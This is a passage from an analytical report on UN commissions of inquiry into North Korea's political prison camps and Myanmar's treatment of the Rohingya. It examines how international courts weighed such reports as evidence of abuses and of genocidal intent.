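The Human Rights Council created the commission in March 2013, the first time it had set one up without a vote. The members were Michael Kirby, Sonja Biserko of Serbia, and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia, who was already the UN's special rapporteur, or independent monitor, on North Korea. Darusman had called for an inquiry in a report that also supplied part of the commission's mandate, so North Korea had some reason to doubt his impartiality.

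The North Korean government rejected the inquiry and did not answer a letter asking its leader, Kim Jong-un, to let the commission into the country. China also refused to let the commission visit its border region, where the commission had hoped to interview North Koreans who had fled.

The commission therefore held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington between August and October 2013. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014). The commission and its staff also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews.

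The commission invited North Korea to send representatives to the hearings in Seoul, London and Washington, where they could make statements and, with the commission's permission, question witnesses. The government did not reply, but the state news agency accused the witnesses of inventing their testimony. The commission put this accusation to witnesses and asked the government for proof, but never received any. Before publication, it sent the government its full findings for correction and again received no response.

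### The case for testimony in public

Most commissions interview witnesses in private, as OHCHR recommends. Kirby's commission gave particular weight to public testimony because outsiders could watch the recordings and judge the witnesses. Its longer report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014), often gives the exact point in a recording where a witness made a statement. Readers can therefore check whether the commission quoted a witness fairly, which they cannot do with an anonymous interview.

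The commission generally heard people in public only if they had no close family left in North Korea, and it turned away some volunteers whose relatives might have suffered for their testimony. Former officials were especially reluctant to appear. The pool of potential witnesses was already small, since no more than 30,000 North Koreans had left the country, most of them from provinces bordering China.

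Publicity can also make accounts less independent. One witness, Shin Dong-hyuk, was already famous from Blaine Harden's 2012 book *Escape from Camp 14*, which appeared in 27 languages (St. Louis Jewish Light, *North Korean gulag survivor honored by Jewish groups recants escape testimony*, 2015). Later accounts that matched the book were therefore weaker corroboration.

Witnesses at the public hearings affirmed that they were telling the truth, but no one cross-examined them on North Korea's behalf, as a defense lawyer would at a trial. The commission could have asked an independent lawyer to test their accounts, which would have made the hearings a better substitute for the government's participation.

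### The evidence on the political prison camps

The commission found that four large political prison camps were operating in North Korea, numbered 14, 15, 16 and 25. North Korea denies that it has any such camps. The commission described most of them as "total control zones", where prisoners stay until they die. Camp 15 also had a "revolutionizing zone" for people accused of lesser offences, who had some chance of release.

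The commission named several of the people on whose accounts it relied:

| Witness | Connection to the camps | Part of the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Kang Chol-hwan | Entered Camp 15 at the age of nine and spent ten years there | Buried more than 300 people who died of hunger or malnutrition |
| Kim Young-soon | Prisoner in Camp 15 until 1979 | Lost both parents and a son in the camp |
| Jeong Kwang-il | Prisoner in Camp 15, 2000–03 | Described guards killing two hungry men who had left their groups to find food |
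| Kim Hye-sook | Prisoner in Camp 18 for 28 years | Worked in a coal mine from the age of 15 |
| Ahn Myong-chol | Guard at Camp 22 | Said guards learned to regard prisoners as enemies |
| Shin Dong-hyuk | Said he was born in Camp 14 and escaped in 2005 | Described hunger, torture and the execution of his mother and brother |

Satellite images supported these accounts. At the hearings, former prisoners and guards used the images to point out places of forced labour, torture and execution. The images also showed that Camp 14 had apparently grown since 2005 and that Camp 25 had almost doubled in size since 2006. The commission had to use commercial images because governments with sharper images did not provide them.

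The images were recent, but most of the named witnesses had left the camps at least a decade earlier. Together, the images and testimony are strong evidence that the camps still existed, but an image of a guarded compound cannot show how much food its prisoners receive. The finding that the crimes were continuing therefore depended partly on the assumption that conditions had not greatly changed. A confidential witness who had been in Camp 15 from 2007 to 2010 gave that assumption some support, though only for the revolutionizing zone.

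### From hunger to extermination

The commission found that the treatment of prisoners included murder, enslavement, torture, rape and extermination. Extermination was the hardest of these to establish, because North Korea had suffered a famine in the 1990s and prisoners might have starved because food was short everywhere. The commission had three reasons for rejecting that explanation:

- Kang described starvation rations in the 1980s, when food supplies outside the camps were fairly stable.
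- The camps produced more food than their prisoners ate.
- Former guards and security officials said that the authorities used hunger to keep prisoners weak and easy to control.

The commission reasoned more carefully here than the Gaza mission had in its finding on the al-Samouni strike, which had not ruled out a mistake. It read the law as requiring only that the authorities imposed the conditions knowing that mass deaths would normally follow, not that they wanted prisoners to die. Some legal scholars require a more specific purpose, so a court might disagree on that point even if it accepted all the facts.

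The commission pointed to similar abuses in different camps over decades as evidence that the crimes were state policy. An entire bureau of the State Security Department ran the camps, and roads and railways connected them to the wider economy. Guards could hardly have built and maintained such a system without approval from the country's leaders.

The death toll is less certain. The commission estimated that hundreds of thousands of prisoners had died since the late 1950s. As a check, it assumed that 10 per cent died each year and applied this rate to outside estimates of the camp population:

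- 1982–1990: 105,000 × 0.10 × 9 years = 94,500
- 1991–2005: 150,000 × 0.10 × 15 years = 225,000
- 2006–2013: 100,000 × 0.10 × 8 years = 80,000

These add up to 399,500, although the commission printed 395,500, apparently by mistake. The assumed death rate affects the total far more than this error does. Nobody had measured that rate, and the commission based it partly on reports that 20 per cent or more of prisoners sometimes died in ordinary prisons. At 3 per cent a year, still three times the national death rate, the total would be about 120,000.

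### What the commission could not establish

The commission could not find out what had happened to the prisoners of Camp 22, which closed in 2012 and had once held an estimated 30,000 to 50,000 people. Some observers thought the authorities had moved them to other camps. Others replied that satellite images showed too little new housing for so many people, and reported allegations that many had starved.

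The commission also could not count the remaining prisoners. Its figure of 80,000 to 120,000 came from a South Korean research institute that used satellite images and testimony. The commission did not know whether Camp 15 still released anyone, and it could not rule out other secret camps.

The commission was equally cautious about genocide. The camps mainly held people for their supposed political opinions or social class, neither of which the legal definition of genocide covers. A Christian organisation submitted that there were signs of genocide against religious groups in the 1950s and 1960s. The commission said it did not have enough information to tell whether the government had meant to destroy religious believers as a group or to suppress organised religion by extreme violence. Answering this would probably require access to North Korea's archives.

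### Shin Dong-hyuk changes his story

Shin was "Witness No. 1" before the commission, according to WORLD's *True lies*. He testified in Seoul that he had grown up in Camp 14 and, at 13, had reported his mother and brother for discussing an escape. He said the guards executed them in front of him. The commission also recorded that guards had tortured him over a fire when he was 14.

*North Korean defector changes account of his life story* (2015) recounts that North Korea tried to discredit Shin in late 2014, while it was fighting a General Assembly resolution supporting the commission's findings. That October, North Korea released a video of his father, whom Shin had believed dead. The Guardian's *North Korean defector changes story after seeing father in video* (2015) reports that seeing his father alive tormented Shin, and suggests that the video may have led him to change his account.

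In January 2015 Shin told Harden that he had spent most of his time in the less harsh Camp 18, according to Newser's *North Korea defector walks back parts of his story*. He now said the betrayal and execution of his mother and brother had happened there, and that he had been 20 when guards tortured him. He still maintained that he had later been in Camp 14 and escaped from it. North Korea demanded that the UN revoke its resolutions based on the commission's report.

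*Forgive Shin Dong Hyok the man* (2015) quotes Kirby as replying that Shin was one of hundreds of witnesses and that his testimony took up only two paragraphs of a 400-page report. According to NK News, Kirby later told a Washington audience that Shin's evidence was a "minor element" of the inquiry.

Kirby's count was wrong. Shin's testimony appears in at least twelve paragraphs of the UN Human Rights Council's detailed report, on subjects including food, torture, child labour and winter cold. The commission had also written that it accepted as truthful any testimony it cited unless it stated otherwise, so it had vouched for an account that was partly false.

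### What remains without his testimony

The central finding of crimes against humanity does not depend on Shin's testimony. Setting aside everything he said is a better test of this than counting paragraphs. Without his account, satellite images and testimony from former guards and other prisoners still support the existence of the camps. Kang, Kim Young-soon, Kim Hye-sook and others describe starvation and forced labour, and Jeong describes executions.

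Some narrower findings are weakened. The commission wrote that children in the camps were expected to denounce their own parents, but Shin is the only witness it cited for this. It explained that the witnesses it named were examples and not necessarily its only evidence, so it may have had confidential support, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

Shin was the only prisoner among the commission's named witnesses who described living in a total control zone that was still operating. The others had been in the revolutionizing zone of Camp 15 or in Camp 18, which closed in 2006. Without his testimony, the evidence about the harshest camps comes mostly from former guards and officials.

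The commission depended more heavily on Ahn, the former guard, than on Shin. Its finding of extermination quoted his statement that prisoners "are supposed to die in the camp from hard labour". The commission also wrote that large boards in several camps displayed an instruction from Kim Il-sung, North Korea's founder, to eliminate three generations of class enemies. It cited only interviews with Ahn for this, but other guards and officials confirmed his claim that staff had orders to kill all prisoners if war broke out. If Ahn had withdrawn his testimony, the evidence that the deaths were intended would have been noticeably weaker.

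Kirby was therefore right that the main findings did not rest on Shin, but he understated how much the commission had used his testimony. The public hearing had not exposed the problems in Shin's account. If North Korea had sent a representative to Seoul, that person could have asked him seventeen months earlier about his father and Camp 18.

### Whether refusing access counts against a state

The commission wrote that North Korea's failure to take up its invitations allowed it to draw inferences "more comfortably". But the commission applied this only to information that already met its standard of proof, so the government's silence could not make up for missing evidence.

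This limit is sensible because governments refuse to cooperate for many reasons. Harwood notes that Israel gave information about the flotilla raid to an inquiry set up by the Secretary-General but not to the Human Rights Council's mission on the same events. Syria likewise let in the Secretary-General's chemical weapons investigators but refused the Council's commission. Both governments seem to have objected at least partly to the body making the request. Refusing entry is also normally lawful in itself, since a commission needs the government's consent to enter.

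A refusal proves even less when a government refuses almost everyone. By 2014 North Korea had not admitted any of the Council's independent experts, or those of its predecessor, since 1995. Suppose such a government would refuse entry 95 per cent of the time if an allegation were true, and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. These figures are only illustrative. A refusal would multiply the odds that the allegation is true by:

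0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19

An allegation that started with a 50 per cent probability would rise to only 54 per cent.

North Korea's refusal to open the alleged camp sites was more revealing than its general isolation. It had shown foreign visitors selected ordinary prisons but had never let a human rights organisation see those sites. If they were only farms or military sites, a short visit to one could have seriously damaged the allegations. If an innocent government would have refused such a visit only 30 per cent of the time, the refusal would raise the probability that the camps existed from 50 to 76 per cent. The refusal is useful evidence, but it does not show whether guards starved prisoners or how many died.

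The International Court of Justice took a similarly cautious approach in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory, but that the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court drew no additional conclusion against Britain from its refusal to produce naval orders.

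Concealment can also be part of a crime. In an enforced disappearance, the authorities detain people and refuse to acknowledge the detention or reveal where they are, intending to keep them outside the protection of the law. By denying that the camps existed and telling families nothing, North Korea met part of this definition.

The commission also treated the refusal to admit UN human rights bodies as evidence of why the authorities had set up the camps. This inference was less convincing, because the camps dated from the late 1950s, long before the UN asked to inspect them. The commission's better evidence was that the authorities had exempted the camps from supervision by North Korea's own prosecutors, who oversaw ordinary prisons.

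### How the findings have held since 2014

A later inquiry by the International Bar Association's War Crimes Committee (2017) supported the findings on the camps. According to *Report Synopsis and Executive Summary North Korea*, it had ten affidavits that Kirby's commission did not have, nine from former political prisoners and one from Thae Yong-ho, a senior North Korean diplomat who had defected. But the inquiry also used the commission's report and heard from Ahn again, so it was not a fully independent check. Navi Pillay, who led its panel of judges, had called for the original UN inquiry when she was High Commissioner for Human Rights.

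In September 2025, OHCHR published a follow-up report on the years since Kirby's inquiry, based on more than 300 interviews with people who had left North Korea. OHCHR concluded that human rights had not improved overall and had worsened in many respects, with tighter surveillance and wider use of the death penalty. It also found that political prison camps were still operating. It did note limited improvements, including less violence by guards in some places of detention.

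The new interviews make it less likely that the commission's broad findings came from a few unreliable witnesses. But most of them are still with people who escaped, and far fewer people have escaped since North Korea sealed its border in 2020. Nobody from the UN has inspected the camps, so the number of prisoners and the fate of the prisoners from Camp 22 remain unknown.

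## How much weight international courts gave commission reports before 2026

No international court has tested the findings on North Korea's prison camps. But judges at the ICJ and the ICC usually accepted similar UN reports about other countries as evidence of widespread abuses. They were much more reluctant to accept them as proof of a single disputed incident or of what a government intended.

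### Congo v. Uganda: when reports agree

Ugandan troops fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) from 1998 to 2003, and the DRC sued Uganda. The ICJ (2005) received a large amount of material from both sides, including UN documents, NGO reports and newspaper articles. It preferred accounts recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular attention to admissions that hurt the side making them. It was cautious about material that came from a single source or was prepared for the case.

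The results differed from one question to the next:

| Question | Main material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ugandan troops join an airborne attack on Kitona, 1,800 km from Uganda? | Press articles and witness statements | Not established |
| Did Uganda create the MLC rebel group? | NGO reports, a rebel leader's book, a UN report using second-hand accounts | Not established |
| Did Ugandan troops kill and torture civilians on a large scale? | Several UN reports that agreed with one another | Established |
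| Did Uganda have a deliberate policy of terror? | The near-total impunity of its soldiers | Not proved |
| Did Ugandan officers loot the DRC's resources? | A Ugandan judicial inquiry and a UN expert panel | Established |
| Did Uganda's government have a policy of exploiting those resources? | The same two sources | Not proved |

Peacekeepers, a special rapporteur, an expert panel and the Secretary-General's staff wrote the UN documents, none of which came from a commission of inquiry. They faced difficulties similar to those of commissions, and the Court judged each document more by its contents than by who wrote it. The Court set aside passages in one of the Secretary-General's reports on the peacekeeping mission because it used second-hand accounts, as acknowledged in the report itself, but relied on other reports in the same series. It also set aside a 2001 report by Human Rights Watch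 but cited a 2003 report by the same organisation as corroboration.

The ICJ found the "coincidence of reports from credible sources" on the abuses against civilians convincing and saw no need to make a finding on each alleged incident. It did not examine how independent the reports were of one another. Several came from the same peacekeeping mission, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reports would have been.

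The Court gave the most weight to the Ugandan inquiry, known as the Porter Commission after the judge who led it. Its witnesses testified under oath, experienced judges cross-examined them, and both governments accepted its report. The commander of Uganda's forces in the DRC told the inquiry that his troops had captured Beni on 7 August 1998, and the Court adopted that date. UN commissions cannot compel a general to testify and rarely obtain such an admission.

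Judge Kateka, whom Uganda had appointed for the case, thought the Court applied its rules unevenly. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, he objected that the Court had dismissed more than 140 documents about Sudan's support for anti-Ugandan rebels as "a bundle of news reports of variable reliability". But the Court had also rejected press articles that the DRC offered as evidence about Kitona.

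Proof of a pattern was not enough to determine how much Uganda owed. The DRC eventually asked for more than $11 billion but had little evidence for many of the individual losses. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* records that in 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five annual instalments.

### Bosnia v. Serbia: the "fully convinced" standard

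Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992–95. It asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to apply the balance of probabilities because the claim concerned a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia replied that a charge this grave required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The ICJ (2007) adopted neither party's standard and said it had to be "fully convinced" that the allegations of genocide had been "clearly established". It applied the same standard to whether Serbia was responsible for the acts. It required "a high level of certainty" for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide.

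The Court did not say whether "fully convinced" means the same as "beyond reasonable doubt". According to Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, lawyers were still arguing about this in 2026. Either way, "fully convinced" is a far higher standard than "reasonable grounds to believe".

The Court also explained how it would judge reports by official or independent bodies. Their value depended, among other things, on:

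- **The source**, for example whether it was partisan or neutral.
- **The process** that produced the report. An anonymous press article ranks well below the product of a careful, court-like procedure.
- **The quality of the item**, for example whether it contained an admission against interest or facts that nobody disputed.

The ICJ found that the Secretary-General's 1999 report on Srebrenica had "considerable authority" because of the care taken in preparing it, its comprehensive sources and the independence of the people who prepared it. Bosnian Serb forces had captured the town, a UN "safe area", in July 1995 and killed thousands of men and boys. The report drew on the UN's archives and classified files, and on interviews with people who had been in Srebrenica or had made decisions about it. Forensic evidence that the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) had gathered from mass graves since 1996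 was also available.

The report's standard of proof was not among those reasons. The Court also did not object that most interviewees had spoken on condition that the report not attribute statements to them. Their accounts were only part of the evidence, and the report described its methods in enough detail for judges to see what other evidence supported it.

The ICTY had also tried people for the Srebrenica massacre. The Court treated the tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive", because defendants had lawyers, could question witnesses and could appeal. It is therefore hard to know how much weight the Court would have given the Srebrenica report without those trials.

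The Court gave no weight to the tribunal's preliminary rulings, including decisions that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that an accused person had committed a crime. The case of Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb leader, showed why. In August 2005 his judges ruled that the prosecution had enough evidence for the trial to continue on charges that included genocide. A year later, after hearing all the evidence, they acquitted him of genocide because the prosecution had not proved the necessary intent.

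The Court also used one UN body's description of a practice without adopting another's legal label for it. The UN commission of experts on the former Yugoslavia had described "ethnic cleansing" as making an area ethnically homogeneous by force or intimidation, and the Court used that description. The General Assembly had called the practice "a form of genocide", but the Court held that the term "ethnic cleansing" had no legal significance of its own. Driving people out could be evidence of genocidal intent, but it did not necessarily mean that the perpetrators intended to destroy the group.

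The Court found that genocide had occurred only at Srebrenica. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it.

Some of the evidence about Serbia's role remained hidden because Serbia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain the full text, but the Court refused, noting that Bosnia had extensive material from the ICTY. The power to request documents can give a court an advantage over a commission, but the judges did not use it here.

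### Croatia v. Serbia: the only reasonable inference

Governments seldom announce that they intend to destroy a group, so judges must usually infer intent from what soldiers and officials did. In 2007 the Court said that a pattern of conduct must be one that "could only point to" genocidal intent. Croatia, which had brought its own genocide case against Serbia, argued that this was too strict. It asked the Court to follow an ICTY judgment that required genocidal intent to be the only *reasonable* inference from the evidence.

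The ICJ (2015) replied that the two tests were the same in substance. To infer genocidal intent, it was "necessary and sufficient" that no other inference could reasonably be drawn from the acts. If unreasonable inferences also counted, the Court said, intent could never be inferred, since someone can always imagine another explanation. It added that isolated acts would rarely be enough. Without direct proof, the acts had to be on a scale that showed an intent to destroy all or part of the group itself, not only to target some of its members.

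This test is stricter than asking which explanation is most likely. Suppose an army shells villages, kills some of the inhabitants and drives out the rest. The judges think it 70 per cent likely that the army meant to destroy the group, and 30 per cent likely that it only wanted the land empty. Intent to destroy passes the balance of probabilities, but the claim of genocide fails if expulsion is also a reasonable reading of the evidence.

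Croatia's claim failed for similar reasons. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed Croats, but thought that an aim of forcing Croats to leave could reasonably explain the pattern. It also took into account that ICTY prosecutors had never charged anyone with genocide for crimes in Croatia. Serbia's counterclaim, about a Croatian offensive in 1995, also failed.

In assessing evidence for individual events, the Court gave no weight to witness statements that were not first-hand accounts, and accepted some others only where different witnesses confirmed them. For reports by official and independent bodies, it kept to the approach it had set out in 2007.

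Adnan argues that the "only reasonable inference" test favours accused governments, because they can almost always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism or a loss of control over troops. The criticism is partly right, especially when a government has withheld records that would show its aims. But an explanation has to fit the evidence to be reasonable, and the test guards against finding intent too readily. The Gaza mission found that the al-Samouni strike was intentional without ruling out mistaken identity, and a court applying this test would probably not have made that finding.

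### The ICC: enough to investigate, too little to charge

The ICC has used commission reports most readily at the start of a case, when the prosecutor needs only a "reasonable basis to proceed". In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, their value declined as the standard of proof rose. Violence broke out there after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept defeat in the November 2010 election. ICC judges authorised an investigation in October 2011. Their sources included the report of a UN commission that had only about six weeks to do its work.

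The following month the judges found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Gbagbo was responsible for crimes against humanity and issued a warrant for his arrest. To send him to trial, the prosecutor then had to show "substantial grounds to believe" that he was responsible. She relied on 45 incidents to establish that his forces had attacked the civilian population. According to the ICC's *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013), the only proof for most of these incidents was anonymous hearsay in NGO reports, UN reports and press articles.

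The judges identified three problems with such evidence:

- The defence cannot investigate or challenge a source it cannot identify.
- The judges cannot assess the source's honesty or knowledge either, so they have little basis for deciding how much weight the information deserves.
- Two reports may appear to corroborate each other but go back to the same person. If their sources are unknown, judges usually cannot tell, and they may not guess.

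The judges did not object to anonymity itself. A prosecutor may withhold a witness's name from the defence before trial, but the judges know who the witness is and can expect to hear from that person at trial. When a published report relies on an unnamed source, nobody will learn more unless the prosecutor investigates.

The ICC judges noted "with serious concern" that the prosecutor had relied heavily on NGO reports and press articles for key parts of the case. They said such material could be "a useful introduction to the historical context", but was not the result of a proper investigation by the prosecutor. This warning did not mention UN reports, but elsewhere in the decision the judges said they could not give much weight to the anonymous hearsay in those reports either.

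A majority of the judges gave the prosecutor until 15 November 2013 to disclose more evidence, rather than dismissing the charges. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi dissented, partly over the standard of evidence the majority applied, according to the ICC. In 2014 a majority sent Gbagbo to trial on the enlarged case. In 2019 a majority of the trial judges acquitted him, finding that the prosecutor had not proved a common plan to attack civilians. The violence was well documented, but the evidence linking it to a plan by Gbagbo and his circle was much weaker.

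### A regional court and the war in Ukraine

The European Court of Human Rights has relied more readily on a UN commission's work. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), it found Russia responsible for widespread killings, torture and other abuses in Ukraine. The court's evidence included reports by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, as well as material from other international bodies and the parties.

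This court calls its standard of proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but allows strong, clear and consistent inferences to meet it. Russia had stopped taking part in the proceedings. Much of the case concerned an "administrative practice", which means repeated violations that the authorities tolerate. The judges therefore had to decide whether abuses were widespread and officially tolerated, a question that commission reports are well suited to answer. They did not have to identify the soldier responsible for each abuse.

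### Why patterns are easier to prove than intent

A finding that there was a pattern can hold even if some of the accounts behind it are wrong, as long as the accounts are independent. A finding about one attack may depend on two or three people, so a single unreliable witness can undermine it. Srebrenica was one event, but it had thousands of victims, and mass graves and criminal trials confirmed what survivors had said.

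More accounts of the same kind help less to prove intent than to prove that attacks were systematic. If an army burned a hundred villages, and this fitted both a plan to expel the inhabitants and a plan to destroy them, evidence that it burned another hundred may fit both plans too. Judges need evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, such as an order, an intercepted conversation or killings of people who were already trying to leave. Much of this evidence would be in a government's internal records, which commissions can rarely access.

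In both kinds of case, clear methods affect how much weight evidence gets. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the pilot of a hijacked plane said that Ugandan officers had told him of their plan to overthrow the Congolese president. He gave the statement only about two months after the attack on Kitona, but the ICJ had no indication of how or in what circumstances it was obtained. The Srebrenica report explained where its information came from, and judges could take that into account.

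### How evidence crosses from a lower standard to a higher one

A finding made on "reasonable grounds" can still help prove a case at the ICJ, because a standard of proof applies to a conclusion and not to each piece of evidence. The commission decides whether all its evidence is enough for its own purposes. The Court later considers the same evidence along with whatever else the parties have produced, and decides whether the total is enough for a judgment.

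A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose judges begin with even odds that soldiers burned a village. A commission's interviews make it three times as likely, satellite images multiply the odds by six, and a witness who stands up well to cross-examination multiplies them by ten:

1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180

The interviews alone would give a probability of 75 per cent, which might satisfy the commission but would not fully convince a court. All three together give more than 99 per cent. Without the interviews, the odds would be 60 to 1 and the chance of error would be about three times as high. These figures are illustrative and assume that the evidence is independent. If the commission had already interviewed the witness who testified in court, the calculation would count some of the evidence twice.

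Adnan makes a similar point about the genocide case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar. Myanmar argued that the Court could not rely on findings made at a lower standard. Adnan replies that the Court is bound only by its own threshold. A commission's evidence may also go well beyond the commission's threshold, as it did on the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

The ICJ's refusal in 2007 to give weight to the ICTY's "reasonable grounds" rulings is consistent with this. Those rulings only decided whether a case could go forward, and the Court could still consider the testimony and documents behind them. Similarly, a commission's statement that it has reasonable grounds to believe something adds little to the evidence behind it.

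The commission's conclusion about intent is the part of its report that the ICJ is least likely to accept. A commission using "reasonable grounds" can find genocidal intent if that is one reasonable reading of the evidence, whereas the ICJ requires it to be the only reasonable reading. The Court could therefore accept every fact in the report and still reject the conclusion about intent.

The Gbagbo decision also shows that judges can weigh the underlying evidence only if they can see it. Commissions often publish short summaries of what unnamed witnesses told them. Unless a witness has agreed to let the commission share her statement, judges may have only the summary and the commission's reputation for careful work to rely on.

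## Myanmar: inferring genocidal intent on reasonable grounds

The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had to decide what a government intended, and courts are least willing to follow a commission on that kind of question. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in the year to August 2018. The mission concluded in 2018 that senior generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, and in 2019 that the state itself was responsible for genocidal acts.

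### How the mission worked

The Human Rights Council created the mission on 24 March 2017, five months before the worst violence. Its task was to establish the facts about alleged abuses by Myanmar's security forces, particularly in Rakhine, so that perpetrators could be held to account. Marzuki Darusman, who had served on the North Korea commission, chaired the mission. The other members were Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia.

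On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), a small armed group, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 security personnel. Within hours Myanmar's army, the Tatmadaw, began what the authorities called "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. The mission immediately sent a team to interview people who had just escaped.

The mission asked Myanmar for access three times and later sent it a list of questions, but received no official reply. China and India also did not answer requests to visit. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the mission interviewed victims and eyewitnesses in 875 interviews. It chose some interviewees at random by walking into parts of the refugee camps unannounced. Where possible, it interviewed people who had not yet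 spoken to a journalist or another organisation, which reduced the risk of counting one account several times.

The mission doubted that entering Myanmar would have produced more reliable information, because witnesses there had good reason to fear reprisals. This is plausible for survivors, who could speak more freely in Bangladesh. It is less convincing for intent, since the mission interviewed no serving soldiers or officials and the army's internal orders would have been valuable evidence.

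Satellite images partly made up for the lack of access. Analysts from UNOSAT, the UN's satellite programme, found that 392 of about 993 villages in northern Rakhine had been partly or totally destroyed between August 2017 and March 2018. They estimated from building counts in sample areas that about 37,700 structures were gone. Roughly 80 per cent of the damage was visible by 16 September 2017, which matched the dates witnesses gave for the main attacks. Rakhine villages next to burned Rohingya ones were often still standing.

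### The estimate of 10,000 deaths

Nobody could count the dead. Soldiers had burned or buried many bodies, bulldozers had since cleared whole villages, and Myanmar's 2014 census had left out the Rohingya. The army reported 520 deaths, almost none of them Rohingya civilians. The mission rejected this figure and compared its own information with two others:

- Rohingya volunteers in the camps had listed 9,208 people as killed and another 1,358 as missing. The mission could not verify the list.
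- Six health surveys by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières produced an estimate of 9,425 to 13,759 deaths in the first month, including 6,759 to 9,867 from violence.

The mission thought that "up to 10,000 deaths" was a conservative estimate. In its legal analysis, it concluded that the operations had caused more than 10,000 deaths, and it later wrote of "the killing of more than 10,000 civilians". The surveys do not quite support this last wording, because even their highest figure for violent deaths was below 10,000. But the surveys covered only one month and could not include families with no survivors. About 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of the scale, although both sets of figures came from the same refugee population.

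### Why intent is difficult to prove

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such.

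"Destroy" means physical or biological destruction, so driving a group out or suppressing its culture is not enough. "In part" means a substantial part, which can be the members living in one area. "As such" means the perpetrator targets people because they belong to the group.

Soldiers may kill villagers in exactly the same way whether they aim to frighten the rest into leaving or to wipe out the community. Only the second aim makes the killing genocide, though the first may make it a crime against humanity, which is also among the gravest crimes in international law. Few perpetrators record their aim in writing.

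### From the acts to the intent

The mission first established that the Rohingya were a protected group and that they had suffered four of the five acts, all except the transfer of children. The evidence was strongest for killing. The mission verified clearance operations in 54 places and had first-hand accounts from another 22. The evidence was weaker for preventing births. Local orders had long restricted Rohingya marriages and the number of children a couple could have, but the mission said only that the mass rapes "may have been aimed at" women's ability to have children.

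The mission then looked for signs of intent that international tribunals had relied on in other cases, such as evidence that the attacks were organised. Survivors from villages far apart described soldiers arriving early in the morning, shooting at people and setting houses on fire, often with help from ethnic Rakhine men. Earlier that August, before the ARSA attacks, the army had flown in soldiers from two of its most experienced divisions. Security forces had also removed the fences around Rohingya homes and confiscated knives. This is good evidence of planning, but a plan to expel the Rohingya could have involved the same preparations.

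The mission also relied on official statements. In September 2017 the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that "the Bengali problem" had become "an unfinished job" despite the efforts of earlier governments. Myanmar's authorities call the Rohingya "Bengali" to imply that they are foreigners. The post suggests that the army was not only responding to ARSA. But large numbers of Rohingya had been displaced under military rule in the 1970s and 1990s, so the "job" could have been expulsion rather than destruction. Survivors remembered soldiers saying "go away" and "you don't belong here", but also "we will kill you all".

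Under government policy, most Rohingya had no citizenship and could not travel freely between villages, and the state had settled Buddhists on land taken for "model villages". The mission acknowledged that wanting to change the ethnic make-up of an area does not by itself prove genocidal intent.

The way soldiers killed people was stronger evidence of genocidal intent. In the villages of Min Gyi and Maung Nu, they gathered the inhabitants, separated the men and boys, and killed them. At Min Gyi they then took women and girls into houses, gang-raped them, locked the doors and set the buildings on fire. Soldiers who only wanted to drive people out of a village would not have needed to round them up or lock them in.

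### The alternatives the mission rejected

The mission considered three other explanations: that the army was fighting terrorism, that the authorities wanted to change the population balance in Rakhine, and that they wanted to displace the Rohingya without destroying them. The last two are similar enough to consider together. The ratings below are this report's rough assessment of how well the mission's evidence fits each explanation.

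| Evidence | Fighting ARSA | Expelling the Rohingya | Destroying them, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned Rohingya villages next to intact Rakhine ones | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| The "unfinished job" post | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible |
| Landmines near the border, apparently to prevent return | Possible | Good fit | Possible |
| Gathering villagers and then killing them | Poor fit | Possible, to terrorise others | Good fit |
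| Killing people on their way to Bangladesh | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |

The mission had good reason to reject the counter-terrorism explanation. ARSA was small, and the army burned villages far from any ARSA attack. Soldiers also raped women and killed babies, which did nothing to defeat ARSA.

Expulsion is much harder to rule out, because most of the Rohingya who fled reached Bangladesh alive. If 10,000 died and 725,000 escaped, the dead were about 1.4 per cent of the total:

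10,000 / 735,000 = 0.014

An army trying to destroy the whole group would probably have done more to block the escape routes. This does not rule out genocide, since intent to destroy part of the group is enough, and an army can massacre some communities while expelling others. The mission's best answer to this objection would have been to say which part of the group it thought the army meant to destroy. Instead, it said that the scale and brutality of the violence "make it difficult to consider any such inferences as reasonable".

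The mission also asked what the authorities would have done if they had wanted to destroy the Rohingya, and called their actions "a veritable check-list". This method shows that the evidence is consistent with genocide, but it does not rule out expulsion as the aim, because dehumanising propaganda, careful planning and mass displacement would also be expected in ethnic cleansing.

### What it concluded in 2018 and 2019

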